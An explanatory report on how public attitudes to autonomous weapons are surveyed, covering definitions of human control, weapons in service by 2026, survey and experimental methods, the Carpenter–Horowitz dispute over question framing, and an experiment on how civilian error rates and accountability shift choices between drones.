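# How attitudes to AI-controlled lethal force differ by group, country and question wording

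## What an autonomous weapon is and how opinions about it are collected

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Diplomats and lawyers use the abbreviations AWS (autonomous weapon systems) and LAWS (with "lethal" in front), while campaigners say "killer robot". Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's November 2026 review conference ended without opening negotiations on binding rules (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

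Pollsters, academics and campaigners have asked citizens, soldiers and AI researchers about autonomous weapons. Some people want the answers to guide the law, partly because the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Others want them to help set the values of AI systems. For both uses, it matters what weapon the respondents had in mind and what answers the question allowed.

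### Who picks the target

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know which object or human being will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

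A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in American forces, excludes them. Few people who hear "autonomous weapon" in a survey are likely to picture a landmine.

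People probably confuse remote-controlled weapons with autonomous ones because neither has a crew on board, but a remote-controlled weapon's operator decides what to attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 were almost purely remote-controlled. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target and explodes. According to Just Security, human operators flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only at the final dive, when its guidance could keep following the chosen target even if the radio link failed. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on in this way, since a person has already picked the target.

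Software that recommends targets is not itself a weapon, because people decide whether to strike and then use a separate weapon to do it. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes an American example, the Maven Smart System, which searches data from satellites, drones and social media for people and objects of interest. However, the Brennan Center also cites media investigations that found Israeli analysts approved AI-recommended targets in Gaza without enough checking, partly because they were under heavy pressure to be quick.

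When a weapon has a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack before it happens. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack. The company had marketed the same drones as having an operator "on the loop", a weaker form of control in which a supervisor watches and can call off the attack. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human on the loop goes ahead with the attack, while one with a human in the loop does not. The Pentagon therefore classes supervised weapons of this kind as autonomous, according to its wording as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

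The closest category to a human in the loop in the US directive is the "semi-autonomous" weapon. Its operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so one decision can cover several strikes. A hypothetical case in Just Security involves a drone swarm that arrives twenty minutes later, when the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then seek out and attack them one by one.

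American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, a mistake Horowitz (2025) set out to correct in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why the weapon is used, but need not control it manually. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped this standard. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then ordered an update of the directive, and a week later the US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned about a rapid revision.

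A respondent who wants "human control" might mean a person who pulls the trigger, a supervisor who can stop the weapon, or a commander who chose the time and the area. Scholars have tried to define the idea more precisely as "meaningful human control". *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) summarises it as a person's ability to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when it goes wrong and answer for the outcome.

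### What armies use in 2026

Most autonomous weapons in service attack objects rather than people. According to the ICRC, their typical targets are missiles, military radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can almost always intervene. The standard example is the close-in defence gun, which ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The surveys are mostly about rarer weapons that select people as targets.

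In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb that June, drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia could keep flying toward their targets after losing the radio signal, but operators had selected the final target groups on their screens. UN investigators described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took that as full autonomy, but the manufacturer denies it. Just Security found no reports of the United States deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also found no official statement that the country does not deploy them.

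Software that recommends targets is in heavier use. The American military has reportedly used AI systems, including Maven, to generate hundreds of target recommendations for Iran, and the Brennan Center says Maven has also been used in Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen. Maven incorporates Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But neither Claude nor any other leading general-purpose model was publicly known to be used in an American autonomous weapon in spring 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

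### Four things an opinion can be about

Even when the respondent and the pollster have the same weapon in mind, being "in favour" of it can mean four things: approving of a country developing it, approving of that country's forces using it, preferring it to some alternative, or judging it morally acceptable. Survey writers and the journalists who report their results often don't distinguish between these.

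Anna, an invented respondent, wants her country to develop autonomous weapons because a rival is building them and she doubts that engineers who have never made one could defend against one. She does not want the army to use them, because she has seen too much software fail. A pollster then tells her that a general will destroy a rocket launcher beside a village, and makes her choose between an autonomous drone, which would probably kill two civilians, and artillery, which would probably kill twenty. She picks the drone. When asked whether it is ever right for a machine to decide to kill a person, she says no. She thinks the drone strike would also be wrong, but less wrong than the artillery strike.

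Anna can hold all four views without contradiction, and she would gladly sign a treaty that stopped both her country and the rival. But she would count as a supporter in a poll about development and an opponent in a poll about morality, and both polls could appear under the headline "public attitudes to killer robots".

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires separate approvals from senior officials for most new autonomous weapons, one before formal development and another before fielding. Jungherr and colleagues also separated two questions in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. They measured support for six military uses of AI, from decision support with no lethal role to fully autonomous lethal force, and separately measured whether respondents reject killing by machines as morally unacceptable.

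Surveys can also measure different mental states. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) distinguishes perception (how someone understands AI and its effects), attitude (a leaning for or against it), opinion (a judgement put into words) and acceptance (willingness to use it oneself). Acceptance fits medical apps better than weapons, because few civilians will ever operate an autonomous weapon, though soldiers may.

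### From a tick in a box to a weekend of argument

Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out people's attitudes or values. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments. Elicitation methods differ mainly in how much work respondents have to do.

A **one-question poll** takes each respondent a few seconds. A question such as "Do you support or oppose the use of autonomous weapons in war?" shows how opinion divides over one wording at one time. If the pollster repeats it word for word, the results also show whether opinion has changed. They cannot show why people answered as they did, or whether they had any view before they were asked.

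A survey's value depends on its sample. A representative sample mirrors the population in question. Pollsters get one by selecting people at random, or approximate one by recruiting from an online panel and weighting the answers to match the census on traits such as age, sex and education. With 1,000 randomly selected people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by bad wording. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, such as students, paid volunteers on a website or subscribers to a newsletter. Making it larger does not make it representative. A survey of 50,000 readers of an anti-war newsletter would measure those readers' views very precisely but could still be far off for the general public.

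**An open-ended question**, such as "What, if anything, worries you about these weapons?", lets respondents give their own reasons, including ones the researcher never thought of. Someone then has to sort the replies into categories, and two people may disagree about whether "machines have no conscience" is a point about errors or about dignity. If 15% mention accountability, that is only the share who thought of it, and many of the others might have agreed that it was a concern if they had seen it on a list.

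**A survey experiment** randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. Researchers often use one to measure how much answers change with framing, which means presenting the same issue with different wording, context or information. For example, 500 people might read a bare question about autonomous weapons, while 500 others read the same question after a sentence about malfunctions. Answers to the bare version give the baseline opinion, which is what people say without any argument or scenario for or against. Because the assignment is random, both groups include roughly equal numbers of veterans, pacifists and other kinds of people. If 200 people in the first group and 300 in the second oppose the weapons, the gap is 20 percentage points. Chance would normally produce a gap of no more than about six points in either direction, so the researcher can attribute the difference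 to the added sentence.

Many studies would report that result as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who give an answer divided by the number who don't. The odds of opposing are 300 to 200, or 1.5, in the malfunction group and 200 to 300, or about 0.67, in the baseline group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. People in the malfunction group were 1.5 times as likely to oppose (60% against 40%), not 2.25 times. An odds ratio means little without the percentages, because gaps of different sizes can also produce the same ratio. Opposition of 90% against 80% gives odds of 9 and 4, and so a ratio of 2.25 again, but the gap is 10 percentage points instead of 20.

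Random assignment is easy to confuse with random selection. Random assignment lets a researcher say that the sentence changed answers among these 1,000 people, even if all of them are students. Estimating the share of a country that opposes the weapons requires a representative sample, and the size of the effect may also differ among other people. The experiment cannot show that the effect would last a week, or that it would persist after a public debate in which people also hear the other side.

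Replacing "autonomous weapon" with "killer robot" in a survey question changes only the weapon's name, whereas adding that it kills fewer civilians than a human pilot would describes a different weapon. A respondent who changes their answer after being told this may still have a stable view that depends on civilian deaths.

**A conjoint experiment** varies many attributes at once. The respondent sees two weapons side by side, each with randomly drawn features (who approves the attack, how often the weapon hits civilians, whether it targets vehicles or people), picks one, and repeats this several times. If people choose 62% of the weapons that need human approval and 38% of those that don't, requiring approval raises a weapon's chance of being chosen by 24 percentage points, averaged across all the combinations. This method is good for comparing how much each feature matters but poor for measuring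 whether people want the weapon at all, since someone who would ban both must still pick one unless the researcher adds a way to refuse. The average can also mislead, because a minority who always choose based on one feature can outweigh a majority who slightly prefer the opposite.

**Budgeted choice** gives each feature of a weapon a price and respondents a limited budget. For example, respondents might have ten tokens to spend when human approval costs five, better sensors four, longer range three and a self-destruct timer three. They can't buy everything, so their choices show what they would give up. In a version called participatory value evaluation, they also explain those choices. The results depend on the prices and options the researcher sets. If human approval cost eight tokens, fewer people would probably buy it, and someone who objects to the whole project has no suitable choice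 unless "do not build it" is an option.

**Moderated deliberation** requires the most effort from participants. They read briefing papers, question experts and argue in small groups, sometimes for a whole weekend, while a moderator keeps talkative members from dominating. Researchers can see which reasons people still defend after others challenge them and, with a questionnaire before and after, who changed their mind. The groups are usually small, and the briefing papers themselves frame the issue. After two days studying the laws of war, participants are also no longer typical of the public, so their conclusions are better evidence of what citizens might think after reflection than of what they think now.

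## The first American surveys and the dispute over neutral questions

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, launched in April 2013. Human Rights Watch had already argued that such weapons shock the public conscience, but its evidence was anecdotal. To measure how common this reaction was, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans that May. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the questions and results.

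The polling company YouGov ran the survey online and matched respondents on sex, age, race, income, education, party and several other traits. In its press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), the university wrongly called this a random sample, though a matched panel is still far better than a convenience sample. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points.

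Carpenter first explained briefly that drones have a human controller, but that several nations are developing weapons that can make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". She then asked, "How do you feel about the trend toward using completely autonomous robotic weapons" in war? She also asked whether people supported the new campaign, which she described as the work of non-profit citizen groups who want "a global treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life".

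| Answer | Using autonomous weapons in war | The campaign for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Fifty-five percent of respondents opposed the weapons, most of them strongly, and 26% supported them. Opposition was highest on the far left and the far right. Soldiers, people with more education and people who followed the news were more opposed than others.

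The 53% support for the campaign is harder to interpret. Few people would object to "human involvement" in a decision to kill, and Carpenter's question did not mention any possible drawback of a treaty, such as losing a defence that could save a ship's crew. Some of the campaign's opponents did not object to a ban, but wrote that the military should decide, not activists.

### Reasons in the respondents' own words

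Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. She published a preliminary sorting of the first 500 comments by theme in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* (2013). Opponents wrote most often that machines cannot judge a situation as well as people can. Many also mentioned accountability, empathy and the risk of error, and a significant number called the idea terrifying or repulsive.

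A year later, Carpenter reported on the political science site Good Authority that three of the four most common themes among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Some opponents worried that terrorists might hack the weapons or that a future tyrant might turn them on Americans. Very few feared a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Hardly anyone argued, as the weapons' defenders often do, that a machine without fear or anger would commit fewer war crimes than a soldier.

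Carpenter concluded that opponents reason from moral principle and supporters from national interest. The comments support the claim about supporters better than the claim about opponents. One opponent wrote, "Robots can't understand what they're doing." This could be a contingent objection, meaning one that better technology could remove. Today's robots would confuse a farmer with a fighter, but later ones might not. It could also be a non-contingent objection, which would remain however well the weapon worked, because a thing that understands nothing should never decide to kill. Classifying the comment under "humanity" does not show which objection the writer meant, and the writer may not have considered the difference.

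Carpenter also argued that the people who answered "not sure" leaned towards caution, so the 55% might understate opposition. In openDemocracy she quoted five of them, including one who said "It sounds like something I would oppose", but gave no count. Many people who are unsure about a new weapon would plausibly rather wait, but five comments from roughly 180 unsure respondents cannot show how many.

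### Does the name frighten people?

Some critics blamed the public's fear on the campaign's choice to call the weapons "killer robots". Carpenter tested this by randomly varying her wording. In the question about the weapons, half the respondents read "robotic weapons" and half read "lethal robots". In the question about the campaign, half read "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half read "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The differences in the answers were small and within the margin of error. She concluded that people fear killer robots "because 'killer robots' are scary", not because of the label.

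The two versions were more alike than they sound. The phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the campaign's name, not in the question about the weapons, and everyone had just read the same introduction, which used the term "robotic weapons". With only 500 people in each group, Carpenter could also have missed a modest effect. Even so, people who read the dry wording opposed the weapons about as much as people who read the lurid one, so the label cannot explain most of the opposition.

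In an experiment published in 2018, which they summarised on Good Authority, Kevin Young and Carpenter looked again at whether science fiction drives opposition to autonomous weapons. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half got the list before the question about autonomous weapons and half got it afterwards. If science fiction drives opposition, those who saw the list first should be more opposed.

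Putting the list first did not raise opposition across the whole sample, and the phrase "killer robots" again made no difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially when the list came first. Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign how much science fiction people had seen, so heavy viewers may be more opposed for some other reason, such as a general interest in technology. But the order of the questions was random, so the reminder itself probably did affect these viewers.

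Young and Carpenter took this as a sign that fears about the weapons themselves, rather than popular culture, explain most of the opposition. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because someone who has never watched *The Terminator* has probably still absorbed it from jokes and newspaper illustrations. A list of titles measures the immediate effect of a reminder, so it can't show how decades of murderous machines on screen have shaped everyone's first reaction.

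### Horowitz adds a purpose

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that Americans disliked autonomous weapons in principle but doubted that the dislike would hold once they heard what the weapons were for. In 2015 he ran two survey experiments on a convenience sample of Americans, and published the results in *Research & Politics* in 2016.

For the baseline question, one group read an explanation much like Carpenter's and was then asked, "Would you approve or disapprove of the United States developing autonomous weapon systems?" Of this group, 48% disapproved, 38% approved and 15% were unsure.

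Horowitz regarded this as a partial replication of Carpenter's result, and opponents outnumbered supporters in both surveys. But they led by 29 points in Carpenter's survey and by only 10 in Horowitz's. Horowitz's sample may account for some of the gap. The questions also differed. Carpenter asked about a worldwide trend towards *using* "completely" autonomous weapons, while Horowitz asked about the respondent's own country *developing* them. Anna, the invented respondent who wants her country to build the weapons but not use them, would have counted as an opponent in Carpenter's survey and a supporter in Horowitz's. Neither researcher had added an argument or a scenario, so even "baseline opinion" depends on which plain question the researcher picks.

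Other respondents read the same explanation plus a purpose for the weapons. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Millar and Moon, 2016) lists the four versions in the first experiment. The weapons were for protection in two versions and for attack in the other two. For each purpose, the weapons were more effective than the alternatives in one version and were not in the other. In the most favourable version, the weapons would be better than other options at protecting American personnel on ships and bases from foreign militaries and militant groups.

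This design let Horowitz separate the effect of the weapon's task from the effect of its performance. Both protective versions put the same troops in the same danger, so any difference in approval between them must come from the claim about effectiveness. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, either because they would protect troops or because they had an advantage over other weapons. Horowitz said in a later lecture that support also rises when people hear that other countries are developing them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News.

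Horowitz concluded that public opposition to autonomous weapons was "contextual", and that it was therefore too early to say this opposition meant the weapons violated the Martens clause.

### A poll with a ban built into the question

Before that paper appeared, a Canadian think tank, the Open Roboethics initiative, had tried to survey opinion beyond the United States. *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports on its online survey, which had 14 language versions and which anyone could take and pass on to friends. The 1,002 respondents came from 54 countries and included 203 Americans, 167 Canadians and 100 South Koreans. The initiative acknowledged in a Robohub article that its numbers were not representative of those countries, even though the article was titled *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned*.

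The initiative's most quoted result is that 67% wanted all autonomous weapons banned internationally. The question began, "If certain types of LAWS are to be internationally banned", and respondents chose the type they felt most strongly about: air, sea, land, all or none. They therefore had to imagine that a ban was coming and choose its scope. When the initiative asked directly whether the weapons should be developed or used, 56% of those who answered rejected both, a majority eleven points smaller.

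The initiative also reported that 85% opposed offensive use. That figure combines the 56% with people who would allow the weapons for defence and people who would develop them but never use them. A defence ministry could describe many of the same people as supporters of development.

The poll's most useful questions compared autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones. The initiative asked people whether they would support using autonomous weapons over remote-controlled ones if their country went to war, and 71% said no. When asked to imagine being attacked, 60% preferred remote-controlled weapons. Someone who opposes all weapons can still answer these questions, because both options are weapons that differ only in the decision-maker.

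### Carpenter against Horowitz

Carpenter criticised Horowitz's paper in a blog post in March 2016. Horowitz replied on the same blog a week later and addressed her points in more detail in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*.

Carpenter's main complaint was that leading questions cannot measure conscience. If a researcher tells people that a weapon works and will save their own soldiers, some will approve of it, but their approval does not reveal what they think is right. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people supply the context by explaining their answers. Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He had compared answers with and without context, as scholars do on topics from drones to same-sex marriage. Carpenter then clarified, in a comment under his post, that she had nothing against survey experiments as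 such. She objected to his drawing a conclusion about the Martens clause from one that, in her words, had asked people to "turn their consciences off".

Horowitz's criticism suggests a broader conclusion than the one it reached. If campaigners cite a poll as evidence of what the public conscience dictates, it matters that different wording would have produced a different result. But an opinion can depend on circumstances and still be strong. For example, most people think lying is wrong but would lie to hide a friend from a murderer, which doesn't mean that the public has no settled view about lying.

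Carpenter and Horowitz also disagreed about what counts as a moral reason. Carpenter treated the protection of one's own troops as an interest, which conscience is supposed to restrain. Horowitz answered that people may weigh harms and benefits to reach a moral judgement, unless the Martens clause assumes, with Kant, that consequences should not decide what is right. His point seems fair for respondents who count everyone's deaths but less convincing for those who count only American deaths, and Carpenter's comments suggest that most supporters were closer to the second group.

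Carpenter next objected that Horowitz had listed only advantages. None of his versions described the weapons malfunctioning, killing civilians or making wars more likely, although her respondents had raised such fears. Horowitz replied that some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than the alternatives, but he conceded that no version described them as worse. He had left out such a version because Carpenter had already found opposition to the weapons, and he wanted to see whether that opposition would withstand the best case for them. He expected that mentioning drawbacks would increase opposition.

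Testing only the benefits was reasonable for his purpose, which was to see whether opposition could fall, but it cannot show where opinion would settle once people also heard the drawbacks. Suppose a sentence about protecting troops raised support by ten points and a sentence about civilian deaths lowered it by twenty. Someone who tested only the first sentence would correctly report that opposition can fall, and readers might wrongly expect it to fall in a real debate. Later researchers did test drawbacks.

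Carpenter also pointed out that half of Horowitz's respondents still objected after he had presented the weapons favourably, and took this as a sign of deep reluctance. Horowitz answered that he had claimed only that context matters. The figure is odd, because it is no lower than the 48% who objected in the baseline. Either it comes from versions that did not reduce opposition, or the favourable descriptions persuaded only people who had been unsure. The second explanation would make Carpenter's case stronger than she made it, because it would mean that the opponents had not changed their minds.

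Horowitz objected that plain questions are not neutral. Any description of an unfamiliar weapon has to include some facts and leave out others, and Carpenter's introduction supports his objection. She told all respondents that "several nations are developing" the weapons, and Horowitz later found that similar information makes people more favourable. She also called the weapons "completely autonomous" and contrasted them with drones that have a human controller, which may well have made respondents less favourable.

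He added that a person who opposes all weapons would oppose autonomous ones too, so a plain question mixes up views on autonomy with views on weapons. This is a good criticism of Carpenter's first question, but other surveys largely answer it. The Open Roboethics initiative's respondents preferred remote-controlled weapons to autonomous ones by a wide margin. Millar and Moon also describe a 2012 study in which Moon and two colleagues asked about arming remote-controlled Predator drones and then about developing autonomous ones. Some participants did not oppose all weapons. They accepted the remote-controlled drones for practical reasons, such as soldiers' safety, but rejected the autonomous ones on the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

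Horowitz also questioned whether most people have an opinion on the subject. The political scientist John Zaller uses the term "non-attitudes" for answers that people make up on the spot when asked. Most Americans pay little attention to foreign policy, and in 2013 few had any reason to think about autonomous weapons. In Carpenter's survey, people who followed the news were more opposed, which is some evidence that her majority was not just uninformed, though they may also have read more of the campaign's publicity. The similar direction of the two baselines does not settle whether respondents held real opinions, because a total can stay steady while individuals change their minds at random.

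Finally, Horowitz argued that outside a survey, people always encounter the issue with some framing. They form their opinions as they hear about a weapon from a general who wants it or an activist who wants to ban it. This is true, but in a public debate people can hear both sides, while each of Horowitz's respondents heard at most the general's.

### Anger, sympathy and phased cyclotrons

Millar and Moon, both members of the Open Roboethics initiative, mostly sided with Carpenter, but for a different reason. They objected to any question that mentions a purpose many other weapons could serve. They asked readers to imagine a poll on whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Respondents who don't know what a phased cyclotron is could still say yes, because they have a view on terrorism. The same could happen if a pollster asks about autonomous weapons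 that protect troops.

They also warned that such questions may stir up emotions that distort moral judgement. In one experiment they cite, people watched either a bully beating up a teenager or abstract shapes, then recommended a punishment for a careless person in an unrelated case. Those who had watched the bully recommended harsher punishment. A question about enemies who attack American soldiers might provoke similar anger and make respondents want any weapon that would hit back.

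Millar and Moon also worried that surveys may describe the weapon as if it were a person. They suggested that a respondent who reads that a weapon will "protect" soldiers may think of it as a guardian and feel some sympathy for it. In another experiment, people chatted with a robot called Robovie, which then wrongly refused them a $20 prize. Half of them said Robovie was conscious, and 63% said it could be trusted. The researcher Kate Darling found that people hesitated longer before crushing a small robot with a mallet if they had first heard a story about its life.

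None of these experiments involved a survey about weapons, and Millar and Moon said that somebody still had to test whether the effects matter in practice. The early tests of wording give little support to the idea that a label alone has a large effect, since respondents viewed "lethal robots" no more negatively than "robotic weapons". In Horowitz's experiment, the word "protect" may arouse anger or sympathy, but it appears in both protective versions, so it cannot explain a difference between the more effective weapon and the other. It could still explain a difference between the protective versions and the baseline. Millar and Moon defended the claim about effectiveness against Carpenter because it at least tells people how the autonomous weapon differs from the alternatives.

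Treating emotion as a source of bias raises a further difficulty. Carpenter counted comments such as "It's sick" as signs of a shocked conscience, but disgust is also on Millar and Moon's list of emotions that can bias judgment. Perhaps the source of the disgust matters. In another of their examples, people who sat at a dirty table judged wrongdoing more harshly, although the table had nothing to do with the wrongdoing. Disgust at a machine that kills people is at least a response to what people are being asked to judge.

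### What more surveys could settle

Researchers can test several of the disputed points. They can add a sentence about dead civilians to a question and see whether it changes people's answers as much as one about protected troops does. They can give respondents both sentences at once, which is closer to a real debate than either alone. They can also interview the same people twice, a month apart, to find out how many had a view in the first place.

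Carpenter later worked with other colleagues to test whether surveys change the attitudes they are meant to measure. In *Breaking Bad?* (2020), they found that Americans understood their country's legal and ethical obligations in war less well after a survey asked for their preferences about war crimes. Reports of earlier survey results could also increase support for such crimes. The study was not about autonomous weapons, but it is some evidence for her complaint that people can learn from a survey what is acceptable to think.

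Carpenter's related work also supports Horowitz's argument. She and her colleagues repeated another team's war-crimes survey with what she called "the most neutral question possible", and got what they considered a more accurate result. According to UMass Amherst, they also found that Americans are more willing to accept war crimes when the Geneva Conventions are not mentioned. Mentioning the law therefore changes the answers, and it is not obvious whether a neutral question should mention it.

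Carpenter and Horowitz disagree about what an opinion is, and better data will not resolve that. Suppose a man opposes autonomous weapons when Carpenter asks him, approves when Horowitz tells him they will protect a ship's crew, and would oppose them again if he heard about a malfunction. Carpenter would treat his first answer as the best evidence of his opinion, especially if he can explain it, while Horowitz would say his opinion is closer to the whole pattern, including how he would respond to arguments he has not heard yet. A politician who wants to know whether a weapons programme will be popular needs the pattern. A lawyer who wants to know about the man's conscience may need neither, because public opinion and public conscience differ. Horowitz and his critics agreed on this distinction as early as April 2015, when he presented survey results to diplomats at the UN in Geneva. Responding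 from the floor in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, Asaro (2015) agreed with Horowitz about the distinction but disputed the conclusions he drew from the results.

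## Experiments on error rates, accountability and dignity

Horowitz told some respondents that an autonomous weapon was more effective than the alternatives, but told none how often it would hit the wrong people. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) included that information in an experiment with 999 American adults in June 2022. It tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they will mistake civilians for fighters, that nobody can answer for the deaths they cause, and that killing by algorithm violates human dignity.

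The objection about mistakes is contingent because more accurate machines could answer it, but the objection about dignity is non-contingent because it applies to any machine, however accurate. The objection about accountability could be either. Someone who only wants a person to be held liable for civilian deaths, regardless of who was at fault, may be satisfied with a law that makes the commander liable. That law will not satisfy someone who wants to blame a person who deserves it, because the commander would be liable for something he did not control.

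### A strike on a Nigerian village

Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated task force against Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. The task force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander was deciding which of two drones to send. A human pilot would choose the target of the remote-controlled drone, while a computer program would choose the autonomous drone's target "without further human input". Either drone would keep the UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

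As in the Open Roboethics initiative's comparison, a general dislike of weapons gave respondents no reason to prefer either option. Both drones also protected the troops equally well, so respondents had no reason to choose the autonomous one to save soldiers, which was the main motive of most supporters of autonomous weapons in Carpenter's survey.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five groups. The control group read nothing more. The other four read about the risk of misidentifying civilians, as shown by data from previous operations. Two of these groups read that the risk was the same for both drones, and one of the two also read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful killings. Of the remaining two groups, one read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier and the other that it was substantially riskier.

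Everyone then said which drone the commander should use. Those who answered "neither" had to pick a drone anyway, and the main results use that forced choice.

The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Quotas set the shares of men and women and of Republicans, Democrats and independents, but 63% of the respondents had a degree, compared with 48% of Americans.

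### From odds ratios to percentages

In the control group, 7% chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other results mostly as odds ratios. Respondents who read that the risks were equal had 2.01 times the control group's odds of choosing the autonomous drone. A modest accuracy advantage multiplied those odds by 10.24. A large advantage multiplied them by a further 1.24, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

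Converting these ratios to shares starts with the control group's odds, which are 7 to 93, or 0.075. A share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Multiplying 0.075 by 2.01 gives odds of 0.151, or a share of about 13%. Multiplying 0.151 by 10.24 gives odds of 1.55, or 61%, and multiplying again by 1.24 gives 1.92, or 66%.

These shares are slightly too low because 7% is a rounded figure. They can be calculated more accurately from the group sizes. The only whole numbers that fit both the 7% and the odds ratio are 16 of the 216 people in the control group and 28 of the 202 in the equal-risk group. The other counts can be worked out the same way.

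| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 216 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 28 of 202 | 14% |
| Equal, and officers are accountable | 31 of 189 | 16% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 117 of 188 | 62% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 137 of 204 | 67% |

A modest accuracy advantage therefore made respondents about four and a half times as likely to choose the autonomous drone, a rise of 48 percentage points from one piece of information. A later experiment by the same team and a fourth colleague found that people in four countries respond to such information in similar ways, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

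The doubling from 7% to 14% is much less robust. It is no longer statistically significant when the researchers exclude people who could not recall the stated risk, or when they weight the sample to look more like the American population.

Even when the risks were equal, 86% wanted a human pilot to choose the target. If respondents had cared only about the stated error rates, they should have split roughly in half. But when two options are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for the human decides the choice, so the 86% figure does not show that the preference was strong. For many people, a modest difference in risk to civilians was enough to outweigh it.

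### What people assume when nobody tells them

The control group received no figures, so its members had to make their own assumptions about the risk of misidentification. To find out what people assume, the team showed the same scenario to 300 other Americans and asked them to estimate that risk. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

People who gave the autonomous drone a better estimate were more likely to choose it, and each point of difference multiplied the odds by 1.036. If these are percentage points, closing the 18-point gap would multiply the odds by about 1.9, close to the 2.01 in the main experiment. The two results come from different people and different methods, so their agreement is some evidence that the control group assumed a less accurate machine.

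Another possible reason the equal-risk message helped the autonomous drone is that the stated risks were low. The team deliberately kept them low, guided partly by data suggesting that about one in eight people killed by American drone strikes is a civilian. Respondents may therefore have learned that the two drones were equally safe and also that both were safer than they had imagined.

The written explanations are consistent with the estimates. Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone mentioned mistakes, for example that AI is not advanced enough "to properly distinguish between targets yet". The word "yet" implies that this objection would no longer apply if AI improved enough. But in the survey of 300, people who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to choose the remote-controlled one, so beliefs about mistakes cannot fully explain the preference.

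### Naming an accountable officer

The third row of the table shows the results for accountability. The share of people who chose the autonomous drone rose from 14% to 16% when they were told that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, a difference that chance could easily produce. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about ten. The team repeated the comparison in a larger survey of 1,037 people and again found no significant effect.

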